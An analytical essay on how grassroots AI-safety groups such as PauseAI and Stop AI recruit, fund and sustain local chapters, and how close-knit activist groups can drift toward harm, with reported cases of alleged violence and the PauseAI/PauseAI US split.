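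PauseAI Australia shows how people in different places can share the work. In a comment on PauseAI's funding appeal, one of the chapter's founders writes that its volunteers can meet a member of parliament on behalf of a supporter in any state. A volunteer in Tasmania wrote one letter to their MP, who offered a meeting, and the volunteer asked one of the founders to attend instead. The volunteer had an address in the MP's constituency, which the founder lacked, and the founder was willing to have the conversation.

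Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a membership group called Firebell that people could join from anywhere by endorsing a statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. Members would get a private online forum and ideas for spreading the word, such as talking to their families at Thanksgiving or ringing bells across a city at eight every night. Members can talk to their families without other members nearby, but neighbours may not understand why one person is ringing a bell. Grace was still asking for feedback in November 2026, so Firebell had no results yet.

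Little evidence suggests that online contact keeps volunteers involved as well as meeting in person does. Centola's experiment on complex contagion took place online, but it measured registration for a forum, which takes much less effort than volunteering. An online team may therefore complete tasks well without helping its members become friends. Organizers could make friendships more likely by keeping the same eight people together for several months instead of inviting everyone to a large call where few people speak.

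### When one organizer gets busy

Even in a city with five volunteers, the group may depend on one of them to book the room, answer messages and notice who has stopped coming. PauseAI lost some of its early groups when that person got busy or moved. It calls its growth at that stage "a bit of a random walk" because small changes in someone's circumstances could have large effects.

The French chapter's success also owes much to one person, Maxime Fournes. He worked on PauseAI full-time and unpaid for two years, as he writes in PauseAI's appeal, and spent most of that time building the chapter. Few people have enough savings to do this. The chapter kept growing after he took over the whole federation, so a chapter can grow without its founder running it. But he was still in the same organization and could presumably answer questions, unlike an organizer who leaves for a demanding job or has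 a baby.

An obvious remedy is to have two leaders. If an organizer has a 30 percent chance of leaving each year, a group that depends on her alone has a 34 percent chance of lasting three years (0.7³). If two leaders decide independently whether to leave, and neither is replaced, the chance that at least one remains after three years rises to 57 percent. If the group instead uses the end of each year to replace any leader who has left, it ends only if both leave in the same year, and its chance of lasting three years is about 75 percent (0.91³).

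These figures assume that the leaders leave independently. A couple who run a group together will probably move away together, and two students in the same year will graduate at the same time. A group may be more likely to last if it pairs a student with someone who has a settled job in the city. The second leader also has to know how to do the first one's work and where the passwords are, or the group may still stop when the first one leaves.

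Small groups find it much harder to replace key people. A city with two active volunteers has nobody to promote when one leaves, so low density and dependence on key people reinforce each other. A national chapter can sometimes help, as PauseAI Germany tries to do when a local leader leaves, but it can't easily run weekly meetings from another city.

To make volunteering easier to afford, PauseAI also set out in a December campaign to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. It argues that the money could give someone who has only a few hours at weekends enough time to lead a chapter. At €15 an hour, €175 would replace the earnings from a little under three hours of work a week, which could be quite useful to a part-time worker. But paying one organizer may make the group more dependent on her, since other members may feel less responsible for work she is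 paid to do. Splitting the money between two people would reduce that risk, though €87.50 each may be too little to change how either spends her week.

### How often do groups close?

Movements normally lose some groups every year. *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (Edwards and Marullo, 1995) followed American peace organizations from 1988 to 1992, as the Cold War ended, and found that about a third disbanded. If the rate was constant, about 10 percent closed each year. PauseAI US hoped to have about 75 local groups by the end of 2026. If it reached that number and lost groups at the same rate, it would have to found seven or eight the following year just to stay the same size.

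AI groups could do better than this, because the threat that had brought the peace organizations' members together was fading, while news about AI became more alarming during 2026. But they could also do worse, because most local AI groups are new. Edwards and Marullo studied organizations that already existed in 1988, so their sample left out any that had collapsed before then. A new group with three members and no money seems much more likely to close than one that has lasted five years.

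A group can also close without its members giving up activism. They may move to another cause, as Pull the Plug's former climate activists did. Some of them came from Extinction Rebellion, which grew through disruptive protest. Its British branch announced at the start of 2023 that it would put relationships ahead of roadblocks, but that was a change of tactics and doesn't show how many of its local groups survived. The number of surviving groups may matter less to a movement, though, than whether former members can still find each other when someone starts a new group.

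### Running out of friends to ask

A group that recruits only through its members' friends will eventually run out of people to invite. Suppose ten members each know forty people they could invite. If those are all different people, the group can invite 400, and if one in twenty joins, it gains 20 members. If the ten members share most of their friends, there may be only 100 people to invite, and the group gains five members at the same rate. Close friendships can help a group stay together, but a group of close friends is likely to run out of people to invite sooner.

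Recruiting this way can also produce a group of very similar people. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race held a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts attendance between "a few dozen and a couple hundred" and describes the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white. Some signs would have made little sense to a passer-by, such as one wishing that the company's computer chips would "chip and shatter". This is one reporter's impression of one protest in a city full of technology workers. February's march in London drew a broader crowd, probably because Pull the Plug was also one of the organizers.

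A lack of concern doesn't seem to explain the shortage of women at such protests. Transformer cites a 2025 report by the organization Seismic, which found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. But their concerns may differ from those of the protesters. Existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group in Seismic's polling.

Recruiting through friends may not be enough on its own to keep a group mostly male. Suppose a group has 90 men and 10 women, each member recruits one person, and 80 percent of recruits are the same sex as the person who invited them. The new recruits will be 74 men and 26 women, so the group becomes more mixed. But if half of the new women leave early, compared with a quarter of the new men, men will make up 81 percent of the recruits who stay. McPherson's research on who leaves voluntary groups makes a pattern like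 this plausible. A group that wants a broader membership therefore has to look at who comes back as well as who it invites.

Humans in Control is trying to recruit beyond the usual circles, particularly among students, parents, and people in smaller cities and rural areas. Parents may be good recruiters because many see other parents every week at the school gate, and they have an obvious reason to care about how AI affects children. They also have less free time, so a group that meets at 7 p.m. may lose them unless there is childcare.

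Rural volunteers face the density problem most severely. Even at one volunteer per 100,000 people, a county of 50,000 would have only a 39 percent chance of having any volunteers. Humans in Control still wants rural volunteers, partly because it expects modest organizing in early-primary states to attract a lot of attention. A single volunteer who questions a candidate at a town hall may be useful even if she never finds four others. She may also feel isolated, and Humans in Control's remote programmes could be the only team available to her.

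John Sherman, who runs an organization that communicates AI risk to the public, told Transformer that the movement should build "an army of surrogates who are regular people", each speaking in their own community. The advice is sensible, but the movement has to recruit these people first. If its members don't know any parents in rural Iowa, it probably can't recruit the first one through their friends. It may have to reach that parent through advertising, a news story or a public talk, and she can then start inviting people she knows.

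### Borrowing members from other organizations

A quicker remedy is to approach a group that already exists. Members of a union branch or a parents' association already know each other and have somewhere to meet. A lone AI volunteer who persuades the branch secretary to let her speak may reach thirty people in an evening, which might be more than would ever join an AI group in her city. PauseAI France recruited six partner organizations for its campaign on AI and jobs, held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities, and collected more than seventy testimonies.

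One of PauseAI Australia's founding directors estimates, in a comment on PauseAI's appeal, that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter still tries to focus its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. That may work as long as the other members are happy to support a campaign that doesn't quite match their own concerns, but those who joined because of a local data centre could reasonably wonder why the chapter doesn't raise it with their MP.

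AI safety advocates disagree about whether to take up a wider range of grievances in order to grow. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the people most affected by AI will fight the hardest, and that protests about jobs, surveillance and children will attract people who wouldn't turn out over extinction. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a movement covering everyone's grievances would drop existential risk, and says that popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. His concern is about what a large movement would demand, so it applies less to a chapter of four people, which will have very little influence unless it grows.

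PauseAI reports a more encouraging outcome from the assembly after February's march in London. It says people who had come because of AI's present harms arrived at the group's own demand for a pause "of their own accord". But PauseAI helped organize the event, and people who stay for a discussion after a march are probably more open to persuasion than those who go home.

Borrowed members may also be hard to keep. Their closest friends are often in the organization they came from and may draw them back. They could add to the numbers at a march without ever taking on a chapter's routine work. In *Strategy Matters*, a study of the survival of local American groups against drunk driving, Edwards and McCarthy (2004) argue that the value of a group's social ties depends on its strategy. For an AI chapter, links to a union may help much more with filling a hall than with finding a new treasurer.

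### When the centre runs out of money

PauseAI warned in mid-2026 that its money would last only until October. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year on average, across more than 15 countries. It said it now needed $300,000 a year to survive, which would pay for the executive team and two conferences a year, but not for larger conferences. Having a professional staff made PauseAI cost more to run than it had as a network of volunteers.

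The British chapter was in trouble even earlier. Miller said PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI had paid all of it, but under the new federated structure chapters had to raise their own money. PauseAI could support the British chapter only until the end of June. In an appeal for core funding, PauseAI UK said it had enough for around three months of minimal spending.

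Members' donations could hardly have filled the gap. If the 100 people who reliably come to events had to cover £100,000, each would need to give £1,000 a year, or about £83 a month. PauseAI France probably pays its employees partly from larger donations, since €10 a month from each of a hundred members would be only €12,000 a year, well short of a salary. A chapter may have to grow much larger before its members can pay for even one organizer.

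PauseAI and its British chapter, PauseAI UK, both kept operating. PauseAI held its London conference in September, and hundreds of people joined PauseAI UK's march in November. Neither group appears to have announced whether it closed its funding gap. The march is weak evidence about PauseAI's central finances, because PauseAI UK was supposed to be raising its own money by then. The alarming news of August and September may well have brought in donations as well as volunteers.

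Money was still short across the movement at the end of November. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) describes grassroots organizations as very underfunded compared with other work on AI safety, and argues that this can give them a "scarcity mindset" in which they fail to act ambitiously. Gates founded Humans in Control and was appealing for money for groups like it, so Gates had a stake in this assessment, but it fits what PauseAI said about its own position a few months earlier.

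Organizations that warn they are about to run out of money don't always close. PauseAI US had a similar scare in late 2024, when Elmore (2024) wrote in *AMA PauseAI US needs money* that a previous funder had given it nothing in the funder's main round of grants. PauseAI US survived, and *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* later put its projected budget for a year at $440,000. Organizations that appeal for donations have good reason to emphasize the danger. But if one funder's decision can create a crisis, local organizers have to plan without knowing what help they will have in six months.

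If PauseAI's central organisation closed, some local groups might hardly notice at first. They get little money from it, and five friends who meet in a library can continue without any. In an older plan, PauseAI offered more funding for national and local chapters only if it raised at least €1.2 million. Under its 2026 plans, it would need about $1 million a year to give new chapters meaningful seed funding.

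Without PauseAI's central team, which welcomes applicants and directs them to local groups, a small group could stop hearing about new volunteers in its own city. It would also lose the conferences, the shared email tool and help from experienced organizers. Members of PauseAI Australia say they benefited from this kind of advice and material as a small chapter. PauseAI is also taking full control of its chapters' web domains and social media channels to protect its message. If PauseAI shut down without handing them over, a healthy chapter could lose its website and followers.

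More money for the centre wouldn't automatically help local groups either. After Donald Trump's first election, thousands of local groups formed under the name Indivisible, inspired by a guide to lobbying Congress. Skocpol and Tervo (2021) argue in *Resistance Disconnect* that the national organization raised large sums and built a professional staff but did too little for local volunteers. PauseAI could make the same mistake if it spent a large grant on communications staff and left local organizers to pay for their own printing.

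A reader of PauseAI's appeal asked how the organization was telling volunteers and chapter organizers that its money might run out in October. They would presumably want to know, and they would need time to prepare. A local organizer could start by asking members whether she may keep their phone numbers on the group's own list, so that she could still invite them to meetings if the Discord server disappeared.

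## When do close-knit groups do harm?

Five friends who meet in a library could carry on without PauseAI's central team, but they would have nobody outside the group to tell them if a plan was foolish. They might also find it hard to tell each other. A member who spends most of her free evenings with the group mainly hears what the others already believe, and she may lose friends if she objects. McPherson's research suggests that friends outside a group tend to draw members away from it, so the members who stay may be those who hear least from people outside it.

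Overlapping ties like those in Centola's experiment can spread bad ideas as well as good ones. Someone who would ignore one friend's talk of sabotage might take it seriously if three friends agreed, even if all three got the idea from the same person.

A whole field can have a milder version of this problem. Transformer describes a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes. Their main complaints were that the community's arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Many leading figures share donors and speak at the same conferences, which may make it harder for them to notice what outsiders find unconvincing.

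### How friends went underground together

Donatella della Porta's research on left-wing militants in Italy and West Germany shows how close ties can contribute to armed struggle. Most began in open politics, where they marched, argued and sometimes fought the police or political opponents alongside their friends. These shared risks bound small circles together. When one member went into hiding, the others could see helping him as a matter of loyalty, even if they had never decided in favour of taking up arms.

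Once they went underground, they couldn't keep ordinary jobs or see their families freely, so they depended on each other for money, shelter and safety. They also lost touch with sympathizers who might have told them that the public was turning against them. To members, a comrade's arrest seemed to confirm that the state was the enemy. Anyone who wanted to leave had to give up their only friends and accept that people had died or gone to prison for a mistake.

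This explains how some people became more committed to violence, but it can't predict who will. Many Italians had militant friends and went to the same demonstrations but never joined an armed group. Della Porta also attributed the violence partly to harsh policing and to street fights between the far left and far right, which most AI safety groups have never experienced. Secrecy also caused much of the militants' isolation, while members of a chapter that advertises its meetings can keep seeing people who disagree with them.

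Friendship alone is a poor warning sign of harm. The Plowshares activists lived in close communities, yet they did not use violence against people. An organizer has more reason to worry if some members start hiding plans from the rest, press others to drop outside friends, or talk about weapons.

### Stop AI's crisis in November 2025

Stop AI's founders broke with PauseAI over illegal direct action, so their group started without the people who had argued for caution. Stop AI also had poor relations with much of the AI safety field. In February 2025, one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. People who regard their nearest allies as enemies will accept advice from fewer outsiders.

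Blocking a company's doors is civil disobedience, and Stop AI presented itself as nonviolent. In November 2025, it alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Transformer reports that the group feared he would attack OpenAI's staff, and that OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices. The report describes no attack on the staff.

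If Stop AI's account is right, a colleague knew what the man was trying to do, intervened, and suffered for it. The group's close ties may therefore have prevented something worse, since someone acting alone would have had no such colleague. But life in a small, embattled group may also have helped bring him to that point, and a public statement written during a crisis isn't enough evidence to tell whether it did.

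PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. Transformer notes that PauseAI had organized a protest in 2024 with the person Stop AI named. Both statements can be true if the protest took place before Stop AI's founding, but few people reading about a threat to OpenAI would check the dates.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about existential risk from AI. Within two days, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over a shooting at the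 same house, then released them pending investigation.

Transformer published its account that spring, soon after the arrest and before the accusations had gone through the courts. It establishes that police arrested the man, but his guilt and motive were still only alleged.

The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the case also renewed scrutiny of Stop AI's protests at OpenAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls such attacks morally wrong and contrary to the group's aims.

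Thirty-four messages in two years is about one every three weeks, which looks like too little attachment to a group rather than too much. People who knew him only from those messages would have had trouble noticing a change in his mood, and he would not have lost much by ignoring PauseAI's rules. But the count doesn't show how much he read, whom he messaged privately, or whether he had close friends elsewhere who encouraged him. It doesn't even show that he considered himself part of PauseAI, since anyone could join the server.

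The Stop AI case involved a senior member of a small group, while the man in the Altman case was, as far as the reports show, only loosely connected to a large one. Both cases rest on allegations, and two such different cases can't show whether strong ties make violence more or less likely. But they suggest that a group should attend to both its close-knit core and the people only loosely connected to it.

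Transformer argues that organizing gives angry people a more structured outlet than violence. It notes that decades of climate activism spread a frightening message to millions of people without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. PauseAI's 2026 funding appeal similarly warns that public concern will find more hostile outlets if nobody organizes it. Reactions to the attack lend this some support. People close to AI safety quickly condemned it, while many strangers on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or cheered. Joking online is much less serious than throwing a firebomb, but a movement that teaches people to write to politicians at least gives them another way to act.

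This argument is plausible for most people, but probably not for everyone. Della Porta's militants came out of mass movements that had offered many ways to protest legally, and Stop AI's founders already had PauseAI as an outlet but decided it was too tame. Someone who believes that superintelligence is a year away may lose patience with writing letters. An organizer can help by saying honestly that a campaign may take years, and by not telling newcomers that the next march is humanity's last chance.

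### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

Disputes can also do harm without violence. By September 2026 PauseAI had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. The LessWrong forum post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* reproduced an email from PauseAI's chief executive to volunteers and drew a long argument in the comments.

PauseAI objected to the way PauseAI US's leaders criticized people. It accepted criticism of harmful actions but condemned attacks on anyone's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also thought that the AI safety community was starting to support a pause, and that vilifying people would make it harder for them to change their minds.

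Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks politeness has failed. She has written that it is wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in "disempowering or destroying humanity." *The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic, she replied only "Sellout." A commenter on LessWrong summarized her case: the world is in an emergency, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and calling people out brings in donations and recruits.

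Her argument is partly about the dangers of close ties. If AI safety researchers are friends with people at the companies, they may be too lenient with them. In the survey of experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, made a similar point by saying that if the founders of the three biggest oil companies were all extremely worried about climate change, something would seem to have gone wrong. But if activists end their friendships with people at AI companies, neither side will hear much from the other, and the activists will depend more on people who already agree with them.

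Many commenters who disliked Elmore's methods also rejected PauseAI's reasoning. They argued that calling someone untrustworthy isn't violence, and that people need to be able to warn each other about dishonest leaders. One suggested, as a compromise, that organizations describe what companies had done and individuals judge the people responsible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, said he would be "frantic to sever ties" in PauseAI's position, though he didn't endorse every reason it gave.

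They also argued about Elmore's call for trials of AI developers modelled on Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War. Some thought this threatened people with punishment under laws that didn't exist when they acted, and would put off safety researchers at AI companies who might otherwise help. Others replied that societies use fair trials instead of violence.

Money may have played a part. One commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major donor to AI safety, had refused to support PauseAI partly because of rules about violent rhetoric, and that this had made PauseAI overly cautious. This is one person's account of a private decision. PauseAI had reason to worry about its reputation anyway, since many people couldn't tell the two organizations apart. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* had already told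 PauseAI that each organization's actions would reflect on the other.

Elmore has made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky. In an autumn 2026 interview with Shapira, a podcast host who volunteers for PauseAI US, she accused Yudkowsky of alienating people and damaging the cause's reputation. Both sides in these disputes worry about losing allies, but they disagree about which allies matter and what puts them off. Nobody appears to have measured whether Elmore's posts attracted more volunteers to PauseAI US than they drove away.

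The immediate problem for local volunteers was confusion. The person who posted PauseAI's email wanted help working out where American volunteers should now put their effort, and another commenter asked for a list of all the groups. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. The split might make joining easier for people like that, but it did less to help an organizer in an American city who had built a group under the PauseAI name and had no part in the quarrel.

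PauseAI aimed its statement at the American leadership and said it looked forward to working with volunteers in the United States, but it had no established American organization for them to move to. Astral Codex Ten suggested, among other things, going to a local meetup for readers of the blog or for effective altruists. A group of friends could reasonably decide to meet at one of these and stay out of the dispute between the two head offices.

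PauseAI US kept working. Elmore told Shapira that its volunteers met congressional staff about four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and found the staff far more interested than before.

### Would a popular movement lose its purpose?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht argues that people worried about AI safety shouldn't try to build a popular movement. His first reason is that useful AI policies keep changing. A movement that had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Dropping an outdated proposal is harder for a movement than for experts, because thousands of supporters who have marched for it might feel betrayed.

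Supporters also struggle to see whether an AI safety campaign is succeeding. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to car design and still measure their progress by counting deaths, but AI safety campaigners can't observe whether the risk of human extinction is falling. Leicht expects this to push supporters towards causes with clearer results, such as protecting jobs or opposing technology companies in general, and expects those causes to eventually take over the movement.

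Leicht also thinks a movement could discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes they did so partly because public opposition looked genuine. If AI safety donors had organized that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Experts' opponents would also blame them for anything embarrassing that protesters did. Some research suggests that radicals can help moderates, but Leicht argues that this works only when the public can clearly tell them apart, which is unlikely if they share donors.

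Leicht would prefer narrower groups that each represent a particular constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright or young people concerned about abusive images. These groups have less shared purpose to lose, and a scandal in one would do less damage to AI safety researchers.

PauseAI takes the danger of drift seriously and answers that a movement needs one clear demand. It describes a pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and says it would support a better way if one appeared. A general pause is also less likely to become outdated than a numerical limit. But this only partly answers Leicht, who doubts that supporters would follow if their leaders changed the demand, and PauseAI has never had to ask its supporters to accept such a change.

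On expert credibility, PauseAI relies on a division of labour taken from the activist Bill Moyer, in which some people inform the public and others organize it, negotiate inside institutions or rebel. PauseAI sees itself as an organizer and leaves most policy writing to specialists. That could protect the specialists' credibility if the public could tell the two apart. But many people confused PauseAI with PauseAI US, so they may not distinguish a protester from a policy analyst either.

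Alex McCoy, whose job at Humans First was to build support on the left, told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the AI safety community's "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates organize, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the law. He also doubts that popular grievances are a distraction. In his view, job losses and surveillance have the same cause as extinction risk, which is that a few executives and investors have enormous power and answer to nobody.

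McCoy is persuasive about what is lost by staying away. He is less convincing about drift, because a law could tax AI companies and protect workers but still let the companies train dangerous systems. At the February march in London, Maxime Fournes told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. One musician there told Transformer he wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. He and Fournes would want quite different laws, even though they could march together.

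In April 2026, Humans First narrowed its coalition, announcing that it would work only with conservative activists and that its progressive staff would start their own organization. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter hostile to AI regulation, presented this as proof that Humans First had always been astroturf. The reorganization doesn't prove that, but the article is an example of the attack Leicht predicted.

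Events in September 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. Congressional staff became more receptive after a warning from an Anthropic researcher, which supports Leicht's emphasis on experts. They were then willing to meet volunteers from a protest group, five months after the attack on Altman's home, so the attack evidently hadn't made all of them refuse such meetings. The account of the staff's change in attitude comes from Elmore and Shapira, who both have an interest in PauseAI US succeeding.

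### Which safeguards would work?

PauseAI's main protections are a code of conduct that every member signs, a revocable licence for chapters to use its name, and a strict rule against violence. It has also promised to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence and not to ally with them. These measures work best on chapters that want to stay in the federation.

The licence gives PauseAI real power over such a chapter, but it apparently offered no way to stop PauseAI US from using a similar name, so PauseAI could only announce its disapproval. Withdrawing a licence because of one reckless leader also harms everyone else in the chapter. PauseAI would probably do better to remove the leader and help the others carry on.

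The code of conduct covers members, but non-members can also post on a public server. Moderators can remove threats, but they can't reliably identify a dangerous person from ordinary messages. If one of a server's 5,000 users is dangerous and moderators wrongly suspect 1 percent of the others, they will suspect about 50 harmless people and may still miss the dangerous one. Moderators should therefore act on specific behaviour, such as sharing a home address or asking about weapons, and report credible threats to the police.

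The nonviolence rule is the clearest of the three. It gives a local organizer a simple reason to refuse a dangerous proposal, even from a friend. But PauseAI made the rule less clear by treating attacks on character as a breach of nonviolence. An insulting post and an attempt to buy weapons require very different responses, and members may take the rule less seriously if it covers both. PauseAI could forbid personal abuse under a separate rule.

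Excluding people protects an organization's reputation but doesn't necessarily change what they do next. Stop AI's founders set up their own group. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman soon after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording, and soon started another organization. Groups still have to exclude people who call for violence, but a member who stays in touch with someone who has left may talk them out of doing harm, or at least notice that they need help.

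The smallest groups get the least supervision because PauseAI Global gives chapters more responsibility for the movement's reputation. Light supervision makes sense for people who have just met, and a group of five volunteers shouldn't need a disciplinary committee. But small groups could still join a regular call with other groups and give every member the number of someone outside their city to contact if a plan worries them. That person shouldn't be a close friend of the local organizer.
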